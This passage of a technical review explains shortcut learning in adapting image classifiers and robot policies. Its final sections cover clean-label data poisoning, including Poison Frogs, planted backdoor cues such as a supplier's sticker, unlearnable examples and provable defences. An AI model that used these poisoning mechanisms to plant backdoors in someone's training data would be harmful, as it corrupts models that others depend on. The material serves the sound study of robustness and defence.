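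PLPD, or "pseudo-label probability difference", is the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original prediction after the shuffling. If a classifier is 98% sure that a picture shows a waterbird and still 95% sure after the shuffling, the drop is only 0.03, and the classifier probably relied on the water. If its confidence falls to 30%, the drop is 0.68, and shape probably mattered. DeYO minimises entropy only on inputs with a large drop, normally also requires low entropy, and gives more weight to inputs that score well on both. The extra prediction adds little time. DeYO took 114 seconds to adapt to 50,000 pictures, compared with 86 for Tent.

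The choice of alteration matters. When the researchers measured the drop with changes that preserve the object's shape, such as rotation and contrast adjustments, worst-group accuracy was only 60.75% on Waterbirds and 4.19% on ColoredMNIST. In another comparison on Waterbirds, keeping the shape test but removing the entropy filter, which selects confident predictions, raised the score from 73.14% to 75.95%.

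DeYO would probably work for the yellow lamp, because shuffling leaves the tint in place. It assumes, however, that shape is the core feature and that the spurious feature survives shuffling, and either assumption can fail:

- **Texture or fine detail can be the core feature.** A correct prediction from the grain of a material would survive the shuffling, so DeYO would discard a useful input. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, point to this weakness on pictures that change visual style. In their tests on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, DeYO averaged 59.1%, the same as no adaptation, while Tent reached 61.1%.
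- **The spurious feature can itself have a shape.** If a worker's glove appeared mostly beside glass bottles, shuffling would break up the glove as well. The model's confidence would fall, and DeYO would update on exactly the inputs that it should avoid.

### Newer methods

Nguyen and colleagues also developed DualTTA, published in April 2026. It combines DeYO's shuffling with a change of style, made by adding random noise to the mean and spread of the features in an early layer. These statistics carry much of a picture's colour, texture and contrast, so altering them should leave its meaning unchanged. If a prediction changes greatly under shuffling but little under the change of style, DualTTA treats it as probably correct and lowers its entropy. In the opposite case, DualTTA treats the prediction as probably wrong and raises its entropy, which weakens the features behind it.

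In these experiments, Tent again lowered worst-group accuracy, from 62.90% to 54.99% on Waterbirds and from 20.14% to 8.99% on ColoredMNIST. DualTTA reached 72.53% on Waterbirds and 68.82% on ColoredMNIST, compared with 71.98% and 65.59% for DeYO. The difference on Waterbirds is too small to mean much. Across three other comparisons, the model's predictions were correct for between 63% and 77% of the inputs that DeYO selected, so many mistakes still enter the updates even with the shape test.

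*Adapt in the Wild*, a 2025 extension of SAR, focuses on keeping adaptation stable. It still selects inputs by entropy and adds constraints to prevent the model's features from collapsing. Collapse is a different failure from shortcut learning, since a model can have stable, varied features and still rely on the background.

The order in which inputs arrive can also determine whether adaptation helps. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a network on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They recalculated the network's normalisation statistics for each batch and averaged its predictions over each picture and its mirror image. This worked well when the styles came in blocks or mixed together. But when the pictures were grouped by class, accuracy was only 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged network. A batch from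 a single class has unusual averages, and subtracting them can remove the features that identify that class. The bottle plant would face this problem whenever a lorry brought only glass.

Their controller, PORTAL, uses a few correct labels to choose between the adapted and original predictions for each batch. It reached 51.28% on the grouped pictures, which is hardly better than leaving the network alone, but it avoided the collapse. The labelled inputs have to be representative. Zhang, Li and colleagues show that if these inputs are biased enough to favour the worse option, adding more labels only makes the wrong choice more certain.

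### Recalibrating the spurious feature

The methods above are meant to keep spurious features out of the updates. Some researchers argue that this wastes information. If 30% of the bottles under yellow light in December are glass, the tint is still useful evidence, provided the model accounts for the changed link between tint and glass.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, propose *test-time label-shift adaptation*. Their model predicts the label $y$ and the spurious feature $z$ together. When the environment changes, the method adjusts these predictions for the new frequency of each combination:

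$$p_{\text{new}}(y,z \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y,z \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y,z)}\; p_{\text{new}}(y,z).$$

The method can estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled inputs. It starts with the old frequencies, calculates the probability of each combination for every new input, and averages these probabilities across inputs to get its next estimate. It repeats this until the estimate settles. Unlike Tent, it doesn't change the model's weights.

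In the December example, suppose the materials are still equally common and the base still matches the label in 90% of cases. Yellow light now adds $\log(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$ to the log-odds of glass, instead of $+2.94$. A bottle with a thick base under the yellow lamp therefore has log-odds of $2.20 - 0.85 = 1.35$, or a 79% probability of being glass.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits and on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the spurious feature was the patient's sex. They trained each model on data with a strong link between the spurious feature and the label, then tested it on 21 mixtures in which the link ranged from strong in one direction to strong in the other. The ordinary model became steadily worse as the link moved away from its training value. Models that ignored the spurious feature performed about equally well on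 every mixture. The adapted model matched them when there was no link and did better when there was a link in either direction.

The results on standard benchmarks were less consistent. Average accuracy rose from 93.19% with ordinary training to 95.23% on Waterbirds, but fell from 88.00% to 85.03% on a collection of online comments. Sun and colleagues tested worst-group accuracy with a version that didn't adapt to the new data, so those results don't show that recalibration protects the worst group.

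The method requires labels for the spurious feature during training and well-calibrated probabilities, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It also assumes that inputs with the same label and the same spurious feature look the same in both environments, and that only their frequencies change. A new lamp violates these requirements at first, because the model has never seen its light and nobody has labelled it. The method suits cases where the link between a familiar spurious feature and the label changes, such as when a hospital's mix of patients shifts.

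*Stable Feature Boosting* instead uses a stable predictor to teach the model the new meaning of an unstable feature. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) introduces the method and proves that it approaches the best possible predictor as unlabelled data accumulate, under three assumptions:

1. The stable feature has the same relationship with the label in every environment.
2. The stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known.
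3. The stable feature predicts the label better than chance in the new environment.

The stable predictor first gives every new input a pseudo-label $\hat Y$. The method then trains a second predictor to guess this pseudo-label from the unstable feature $U$ alone. Since some pseudo-labels are wrong, the result needs a correction. If the pseudo-labels are right for a fraction $\epsilon_0$ of class 0 and $\epsilon_1$ of class 1, then

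$$P(Y=1 \mid U) = \frac{P(\hat Y=1 \mid U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}.$$

For the bottles, the base gives glass a probability of either 90% or 10%. The method draws each pseudo-label at random with that probability, so the pseudo-label is right in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of cases. Under the December lamp, 37.2% of the pseudo-labels are "glass". The correction gives $(0.372+0.82-1)/0.64 = 0.30$, the true share of glass. Combining this share with the evidence from the base gives the same 79% as before.

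Unlike ordinary pseudo-labelling, Stable Feature Boosting learns how to use the unstable feature from labels produced without it. In a synthetic test where the spurious link reversed, an ordinary model scored 9.9% both before and after training on its own pseudo-labels, while Stable Feature Boosting scored 89.2%. On ColoredMNIST with the colours reversed, its stable predictor alone scored 70.6% and the full method scored 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on correct labels from the new environment. Gains on PACS were smaller, and on Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

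The second assumption may not always be necessary, since the method also scored 88.6% on synthetic data that violated it. The first is harder to do without. The method has to learn a stable, calibrated predictor from several labelled environments, which the paper describes as perhaps the greatest practical challenge. If that predictor has learned the shortcut, its pseudo-labels will pass it on.

Both methods also need a fresh estimate whenever the link changes. If the plant kept using an estimate from the original window, the old shortcut would return.

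## Which changes in real surroundings have become shortcuts?

Researchers have found models that rely on camera settings, image file compression and the position of a robot's camera. The evidence that models rely on text stamped on X-rays is weaker. In nearly all of this work, researchers trained or fine-tuned a model once on a fixed dataset, then tested it with its weights frozen. The results therefore show which everyday perturbations a model can learn to rely on, but not how quickly it would learn to do so while updating during deployment, or whether later data would correct that reliance.

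### Cameras and image files

Photographs carry traces of how people took and stored them. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint patterns in the pixels, and different lenses and sensors leave their own patterns. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 pretrained image encoders preserve these traces. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use to classify the picture or find similar ones.

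Researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output to identify which of six JPEG settings they had applied to a picture. Guessing would give 17% accuracy. The best results were above 80% and came from encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. The classifiers could also identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera, even with 95% of each picture covered to hide its subject. Their accuracy was better than the 11% expected by chance, and exceeded 30% with some encoders.

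An encoder can preserve a trace that doesn't affect recognition. To test for an effect, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older type of digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph as a query and had to find its partner in a collection. One encoder ranked the partner first almost every time when the wrong photographs came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the query.

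*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines how encoders come to depend on such traces. Photographers use different settings for different subjects. In about 40 million captioned web images with camera data, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens. The settings therefore predict the caption, even when every caption is correct.

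The strength of such a link can be measured by Cramér's $V$, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association):

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;k-1)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $r$ the number of settings, $k$ the number of classes, and $\chi^2$ the usual measure of how far the counts depart from independence. $V$ between JPEG settings and image classes was only 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. The yellow tint in the bottle example, which matches the material 95% of the time, would have a $V$ of 0.9, although values from tables of different sizes aren't strictly comparable.

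Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to the traces, but the two collections also differ in size and the training recipes weren't identical. A controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues gives better evidence. They assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 JPEG settings, recompressed every image using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. About 45 classes share each setting, so a setting can't identify a class by itself, but it narrows the choice considerably.

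Weak links between compression and class caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on the original test images. With strong links, accuracy fell on those images but rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training set. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, neither of which the researchers had linked to the classes. A shortcut based on one kind of file trace may therefore fail when a different part of the equipment changes.

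Linking all the images in some classes to a JPEG setting had a stronger effect than linking some of the images in every class. The stronger case could arise in deployment if all the pictures of one product came from a single supplier's camera.

The effect was small in ordinary training. For a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet-1k, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points depending on whether images of the right class or of the wrong classes shared the test image's JPEG setting. Adding colour changes, greyscale and blur during training reduced this gap to 1.4 points. On its own, an extra linear layer that was trained to hide the JPEG setting, after the network had been trained, reduced it to 0.8 points. Using both methods reduced it to 0.3 points but also lowered overall accuracy from 78.2% to 76.5%.

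ImageNet combines pictures from many sources, which keeps the link between file traces and image class weak. The data in an adaptation window is rarely so mixed. If the bottle plant updated its camera software during a week when mostly glass arrived, the link between file traces and material could be far stronger than the one in ImageNet.

### Annotations on chest X-rays

Hospital software often stamps a patient number or hospital code in the corner of an X-ray. If one hospital treats more people with a disease, its code predicts the disease, much as the viewing direction did in the PadChest experiment. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the part of a network that responds to these stamps.

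A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, and its *attention heads* set how much information it takes from each one. The network in the study had 144 heads and was pretrained on ordinary photographs. On one X-ray, a single head gave 34.6% of its attention to a patch containing a stamp, compared with 0.5% if its attention were spread evenly. Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted an image as affected if this head's average attention per patch was more than twice as high in the top-left corner as in the centre. Of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, 123 were affected.

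They then replaced the corner with artificial tissue texture. The head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the affected images and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99), so the content of the corner was at least partly responsible.

Fine-tuning the whole network on 200 X-rays for 15 passes did little to change this. Of the 123 affected images, 121 remained affected, and the total rose to 125. The average ratio of corner attention to lung attention did fall, from 35.6 to 29.2.

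Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that correct disease labels gave no gradient against the head because the stamps predicted the disease throughout fine-tuning. A simple model makes the argument precise. Let $y$ be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let $p$ be the model's probability of disease. Let $s$ be $+1$ for the stamp of a hospital with many sick patients and $-1$ for any other stamp. If $s$ enters the log-odds with weight $w$, a gradient step on the logistic loss changes that weight by

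$$\Delta w = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,s\big].$$

A healthy patient with the first hospital's stamp lowers $w$, and a sick patient with the same stamp raises it. Overall, the weight falls only if the model relies on the stamp more than the labels justify. Correct labels raise the weight as long as the stamp provides information that the model hasn't yet used.

The study didn't test this explanation, and its other findings suggest a different one. The head already attended to the corners before the network trained on any X-rays, so the disease labels can't have caused this. If the head also has little influence on the diagnosis, its gradient will be small whether or not the stamps predict disease, and a short fine-tuning run will barely change it.

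In a separate network fine-tuned to diagnose X-rays, switching off this head changed 4.9% of the diagnoses for affected images and 5.2% for the others. Switching off two more heads with concentrated attention raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute the lack of a specific effect to other components carrying the same information about the stamps. But a classifier that didn't use the stamps would produce the same result. The experiment therefore shows that attention to an irrelevant feature can survive fine-tuning on correct labels, but not that the diagnoses depended on that feature. Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose a more decisive comparison between a network fine-tuned on X-rays with consistent stamps and one fine-tuned on the same number without stamps.

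### Robots that ignore instructions

A generalist robot policy is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator, they instructed three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

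They reproduced the problem with a real robot arm and $\pi_0$, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets. For fine-tuning, they recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all with the left camera, and 20 with a snack bag, all with the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time, and either the instruction or the camera's position was enough to determine which one to move.

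The test swapped the cameras. People watched each trial and scored it 1 if the arm clearly performed the task associated with the camera, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if the behaviour was unclear.

| Data for fine-tuning | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded with both cameras | 0.00 | 75% |
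| Plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The demonstrations with the third object helped because they paired the left camera with two different tasks, so the camera's position alone could no longer determine the action. They contained no direct counterexamples, since moving the tissue bag still never appeared with the right camera. The third row shows the effect of data augmentation without new recordings. An image-generation model redrew every image from the other camera's position, so each task appeared from both sides.

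Each condition had only ten trials, so the percentages are imprecise. Adding the third object also meant adding demonstrations, which may explain some of the higher success rate. The shortcut's disappearance is harder to explain by the extra demonstrations alone, and it fits Xing and colleagues' account of how robot datasets create shortcuts.

### Diversity and fragmentation

A robotics laboratory usually records a few tasks in a few scenes, with its cameras in fixed places. When many of these datasets are combined into one large collection, they overlap little. Open X-Embodiment, one such collection, contains about 182,000 tasks, of which only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues call this *fragmentation*. They argue that fragmentation and a lack of diversity within each sub-dataset together cause shortcuts.

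Write $u$ for a factor that determines the correct action, such as the instruction, and $v$ for an irrelevant one, such as the camera's position. Suppose there are two sub-datasets of equal size, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each. They can still be linked in the combined data, because the camera's position reveals the sub-dataset, which in turn reveals something about the task. A normalised measure of this link is

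$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how varied a factor is, in bits, and the mutual information $I$ measures how many bits one factor reveals about the other. If the sub-datasets share no tasks and no camera positions,

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{D+4},$$

where $D$ is the sum of the entropies of both factors within both sub-datasets. With one task and one camera position in each, $D=0$ and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions in each, $D=8$ and $\bar I$ falls to one third.

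The proof also shows that removing the shared information between $u$ and $v$ requires the sub-datasets to overlap. Without overlap, $I(u,v)$ is exactly one bit, however diverse the sub-datasets are, because the camera's position still identifies the sub-dataset. Diversity only makes that bit a smaller part of what the policy has to learn.

Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound on $\bar I$ that falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and camera positions. The proof works only if each shared task and position is equally common in both sub-datasets. For example, the left camera and the first of two tasks might each occur in 90% of the recordings in one sub-dataset and 10% in the other. The sub-datasets then share every task and position, but camera position still predicts the task 82% of the time in the combined data. Adding a few recordings from the other camera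 may therefore leave much of the correlation between camera position and task.

In simulations with three policies, Xing and colleagues varied the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset and the distance between the two ranges. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the shortcut and raised success on new combinations of task and angle from zero. But more varied angles helped only when the angle remained independent of the task. When they increased the number of angles from two to ten by giving each task its own angle, one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

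Distance may also explain why the policies followed the scene rather than the instruction. In a linear model, moving the camera positions of two sub-datasets $t$ times as far apart makes the initial gradient for camera position about $t$ times as large. The tint had a similar advantage in the bottle regression because of its larger scale. In Open X-Embodiment, the sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions, as measured by pretrained networks' features.

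The passage of time can create such a link. In one part of the collection, recorded in a Berkeley laboratory, people's activity changed the background over time while the tasks also changed. A policy that updated on each stretch of recordings in turn could learn to associate a task with whatever was behind the robot when that task was recorded. However, Xing and colleagues trained their policies on complete datasets and didn't test this.

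### A correction without retraining

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, propose a correction that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. At each step, the method runs the policy on the camera image $o$ and on a copy $\hat o$ in which an image-editing program has removed the objects relevant to the task. An object detector locates these objects in the first image, and a tracking model follows them from then on. If an action remains likely after the objects disappear, something else in the picture must be supporting it. The method therefore changes the probability of each action $a$, given the instruction $\ell$, to

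$$\pi^*(a \mid o,\ell) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o,\ell)}{\pi(a \mid \hat o,\ell)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a policy gives the correct action a probability of 45% and the shortcut action 55%, and that these change to 20% and 80% when the object is gone. With $\alpha = 1$, the correct action's probability rises to about 73%.

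Some policies, including $\pi_0$, output an action without giving its probability. For these, Wu and colleagues sample 24 actions and estimate the probabilities from how closely the samples cluster.

In simulation, the average success rate over nine tasks rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo and from 63.9% to 69.6% for $\pi_0$. Not every task improved. Octo's success rate at closing drawers, for example, fell from 31% to 21%. On a real arm, $\pi_0$'s average success rate over six tasks rose by 108% in relative terms, and it took 24% longer to finish. These averages include tasks that started with very low success rates. Success at stacking cubes, for example, doubled from 5% to 10%, which is one extra success in 20 trials.

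The method also made OpenVLA less sensitive to clutter. Adding many irrelevant objects to the background reduced its success rate at picking up a Coke can from 25% to 14% without the correction, and from 40% to 36% with it.

The formula can only amplify an influence that the object already has. If a policy ignores the object completely, removing the object doesn't change the action probabilities, so the ratio is 1 for every action and the correction does nothing. This could happen in the two-camera experiment if the camera's position alone determined which bag the arm reached for. The correction also leaves the shortcut in the weights, so the policy would need correcting at every step, and further training could strengthen the shortcut.

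### State-confounded reinforcement learning

The robot policies learned by imitating demonstrations, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning can also acquire a shortcut, even if its reward correctly scores everything it does. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a self-driving car that usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Daylight doesn't cause the traffic, but both vary with the daily rhythm of human activity, which the car doesn't observe. A car that learned to drive fast whenever it was dark would do well on most nights, but could crash on a dark road crowded after a concert.

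Ding and colleagues describe this as a *state-confounded* decision process. The state $s_t$ has several components, such as brightness and traffic density, and an unobserved cause $c_t$ affects more than one of them:

$$s^{i}_{t+1} \sim P_i(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, c_t), \qquad c_t \sim P_c.$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action. A policy trained in the ordinary way maximises its expected reward under the $P_c$ that held during training. Ding and colleagues instead look for the policy $\pi$ that does best under the worst distribution in a set $U(P_c)$ around the original one:

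$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\tilde P_c \in U(P_c)}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Many earlier robust methods add small disturbances to the state or to its changes over time. Such disturbances rarely turn an empty dark road into a crowded one, so they don't break the link between darkness and light traffic.

The algorithm replaces one component of a recorded state with a value from another recorded state, so it can combine darkness with heavy traffic. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward. This produces artificial counterexamples, much as the generated camera views did for the robot arm. The algorithm did better than the comparison methods on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks.

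These agents come closest to online adaptation of the systems described here, because their weights changed as new experience arrived. But they learned in simulators, before they were tested. A car that kept learning on real roads might go months without driving in heavy traffic at night, and Ding and colleagues' experiments don't show how strong its shortcut would be after that long.

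## Can someone cause a shortcut on purpose without touching the labels?

Yes, an attacker who can add or alter training inputs can make a model fail even when every label is correct. Researchers call this *clean-label poisoning*. The attacker often needs little access, because many systems train on data from outsiders. For example, a spammer contributes to a spam filter's training set just by sending emails.

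An attacker may want the model to misclassify a specific input, respond to a planted cue, or learn nothing useful from the data. Planted cues and "unlearnable" data create shortcuts in the strict sense, because the model relies on a feature that later stops predicting the label. An attack on a single input usually moves the model's decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs assigned to different classes.

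### Poison Frogs

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "clean-label attacks" in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They wanted to make a network misclassify one unaltered target picture, such as a fish. To do this, they added a training picture that a person would correctly label as a dog, but that the network represented almost exactly like the fish.

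In the main experiment, they took a pretrained image network and retrained only its last layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, and the attack succeeded every time. The network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Its accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the attack.

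Fixed features make the attack easy. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of a picture and $w \cdot \phi(x) + b$ for the last layer's score. The scores of the poison $p$ and the target $t$ can differ by at most

$$|w\cdot\phi(p) - w\cdot\phi(t)| \;\leq\; \|w\|\,\|\phi(p)-\phi(t)\|.$$

If the poison and the fish picture have nearly the same features, a last layer with moderate weights has to give both the same answer. Retraining fits that layer to the poison's correct label, "dog", so the fish gets that label too. Retraining turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. This isn't a shortcut in the strict sense, because no spurious feature came to predict "dog" across the training set.

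A single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a smaller network. The early layers changed until the poison's features again resembled those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The attack then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint trace of the target blended in, and succeeded about 60% of the time. The boundary hardly moved, but the target's features shifted towards the wrong class. This is closer to a shortcut, since about 50 training pictures with that class's label contained traces of the target.

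The two experiments used different networks and datasets, so the gap between one poison and 50 doesn't measure the effect of fixed features alone. The last layer in the main experiment also had more weights than there were training pictures, which let it fit the poison without misclassifying any other picture. Still, the mechanism suggests that retraining only the final layer, which can undo much of an accidental shortcut, also makes this attack easiest to carry out.

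### Planted cues

A planted cue, or *backdoor*, is a feature that an attacker links to a label during training and uses later to control the output. Suppose a supplier puts a sticker on some of its glass bottles. The scale still labels them correctly, but the model may learn to associate the sticker with glass. The supplier can then get plastic bottles sorted into the glass bin by putting stickers on them. The sticker is a shortcut like the yellow lamp, except that the supplier controls when it appears.

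Some early backdoor attacks used mislabelled pictures, but correct labels are enough, as Lesort's experiment with coloured squares showed.

In the noisy bottle example, where the base matches the label 90% of the time, a few stickers would be enough to cause a shortcut. Suppose a window contains 500 bottles of each material, with stickers on $k$ of the glass ones and none of the plastic ones. Suppose also that the classifier adds one imaginary bottle to each count before estimating the frequencies. A sticker then adds $\log(k+1)$ to the log-odds of glass, while a thin base subtracts $\log 9$. With nine stickers, the classifier classifies a stickered bottle as glass even if its base is thin. Its predictions for bottles without stickers stay the same.

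Counterexamples would weaken the cue. If 50 glass bottles had stickers, adding stickers to five plastic bottles would reduce the sticker's contribution to $\log(51/6)$, just below $\log 9$. But the plant would have to know which cue to look for. If the base predicted the material perfectly, the attack would work only if the sticker were easier to learn than the base.

### Unlearnable examples

Some people want to publish photographs without letting others train models on them. *Unlearnable examples* are pictures with perturbations, usually too faint to see, that predict the class. A network trained on them reaches high training accuracy but does badly on unaltered pictures.

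The perturbations work as easy features tied to classes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) points out that simple linear models can recognise many of them. A network can therefore learn them before it learns the shapes of objects. If every training picture carries its class's perturbation, the training set also has no counterexamples to correct the shortcut.

Pretraining weakens this effect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested six existing methods and their own, BAIT, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones:

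| Method | Accuracy, starting from random weights | Accuracy, starting from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| Linear separable perturbation | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| Game unlearnable example | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| Universal perturbation generator | 41.3% | 65.7% |
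| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% |

Guessing would score 10%, and the pretrained network scored 84.1% after training on unaltered pictures. The game unlearnable example was the only older method that worked here, but it failed on a larger pretrained network, which scored 71.4%.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the useful object features a pretrained network already has. As they replaced its layers one by one with random ones, the protection gradually returned. Keeping either of the first two layers fixed during training raised accuracy for several methods. The perturbations therefore seem to work partly by disrupting early layers, which usually detect edges and textures.

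BAIT counters pretraining by designing each class's perturbation to pull pictures of other classes towards that class, so that the perturbation overrides the visible object. On three other pretrained networks, it limited CIFAR-10 accuracy to 14.8–22.1%. But this protection has two limits.

- **Unprotected pictures.** When BAIT altered 90% of the training pictures, accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 67.6% for training on the unaltered tenth alone. The protected pictures contributed little, but whoever trained on the mixture still got a working model.
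- **Compression.** Saving the training pictures as very low-quality JPEGs raised accuracy under BAIT to 68.1%. This defence is costly, because the same compression lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 74.0% when the pictures were unaltered. A milder setting, with less visible damage, raised accuracy under BAIT only to 27.5%.

A model that adapts online has usually been pretrained, and its stream often mixes data from many sources. Both facts make it harder to turn an entire adaptation window into unlearnable data. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also treats pretrained weights as the realistic case and examines how perturbations interact with fixed and trainable layers.

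### What correct labels can guarantee

Correct labels do protect average accuracy under some conditions. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, consider an attacker who sees $n$ ordinary training examples and adds any number of correctly labelled ones. If some rule in the available class is always right, then any rule in the class that fits all the data has an expected error of at most

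$$O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(n/d)}{n}\right)$$

on new ordinary inputs. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker can't make the true rule look bad, and the ordinary examples still rule out most of the bad ones.

This guarantee offers little protection against the shortcuts described above. It requires the $n$ ordinary examples to remain in the data, but someone who makes a whole dataset unlearnable alters them all. For a large network, $d$ can also be far greater than the number of examples in an adaptation window, and the bound then exceeds 100%.

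An attacker can still make a model with low average error misclassify a particular input. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) define the *attackable rate* as the share of inputs that an attacker could make the model misclassify by adding correctly labeled training examples chosen for that input. They illustrate it with rules that label one interval between 0 and 1 as positive and everything else as negative.

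Suppose the true answer is always negative, and 99 evenly spaced training examples leave 100 gaps. A learner that marks the longest gap as positive makes no training errors and is wrong on only about 1% of inputs. But an attacker can choose any gap and make it the longest by adding a correctly labeled example to each of the others. The attacker can therefore cause an error on almost any input, while the average error stays at about 1%. A learner that marks only the shortest interval containing all the positive examples as positive, or nothing if there are none, doesn't have this weakness.

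That safer learner is a case of the *Closure* algorithm, which labels an input positive only if every rule that fits the data does. More correct examples can only enlarge its positive region, which never extends beyond the true one, so they can only shrink the set of inputs it gets wrong. Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, calls a learner with this property *insertion-stable*. The networks in *Poison Frogs* lacked it, since a single correct example could make them misclassify a picture they had got right.

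Blum and colleagues prove that the following number of examples keeps the attackable rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, for any class of rules in which the overlap of two positive regions is also a possible positive region:

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(21d + 16\ln\frac{3}{\delta}\right).$$

Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides are such a class, with $d=4$. About 3,000 examples guarantee, with 95% probability, that at most 5% of inputs are attackable, however many correctly labeled examples the attacker adds. Similar guarantees exist for unions of a limited number of intervals and for all classes with a VC dimension of 1.

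Linear classifiers are much harder to protect. In two or more dimensions, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate if inputs may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. In the proof, the attacker adds a mirror image of the real data that meets the original only at the target. The learner can't distinguish the real data from the copy, so it misclassifies the target half the time.

A gap between the classes makes protection possible, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This growth can occur for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier that maximises the margin, even when the attacker adds only one example. With 2,048 features, as many as the last layer had in the main *Poison Frogs* experiment, a 5% attackable rate requires at least about 231,000 examples for a worst-case distribution. Real features may be easier to protect.

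A defence exists for any class with a finite VC dimension if the attacker can add at most $t$ examples. The learner splits the data at random into $10t+1$ blocks, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least $5t+1$ classifiers are wrong, and the attacker can have influenced at most $t$ of them. At least $4t+1$ must therefore be wrong without the attacker's influence, which is rare if each block is large enough. To withstand ten poisoned examples, a plant with 10,000 pictures would have to train 101 classifiers on about 99 pictures each. The number of examples needed grows almost in proportion to $t$, and Blum and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can avoid this growth.

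### Poisoning a live stream

In a stream, the attacker can act between updates, but the learner can also decline to answer. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model of this situation. At each step, either an ordinary input arrives or the attacker inserts one. The learner predicts or abstains, then sees the correct label, but never finds out which inputs were the attacker's. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

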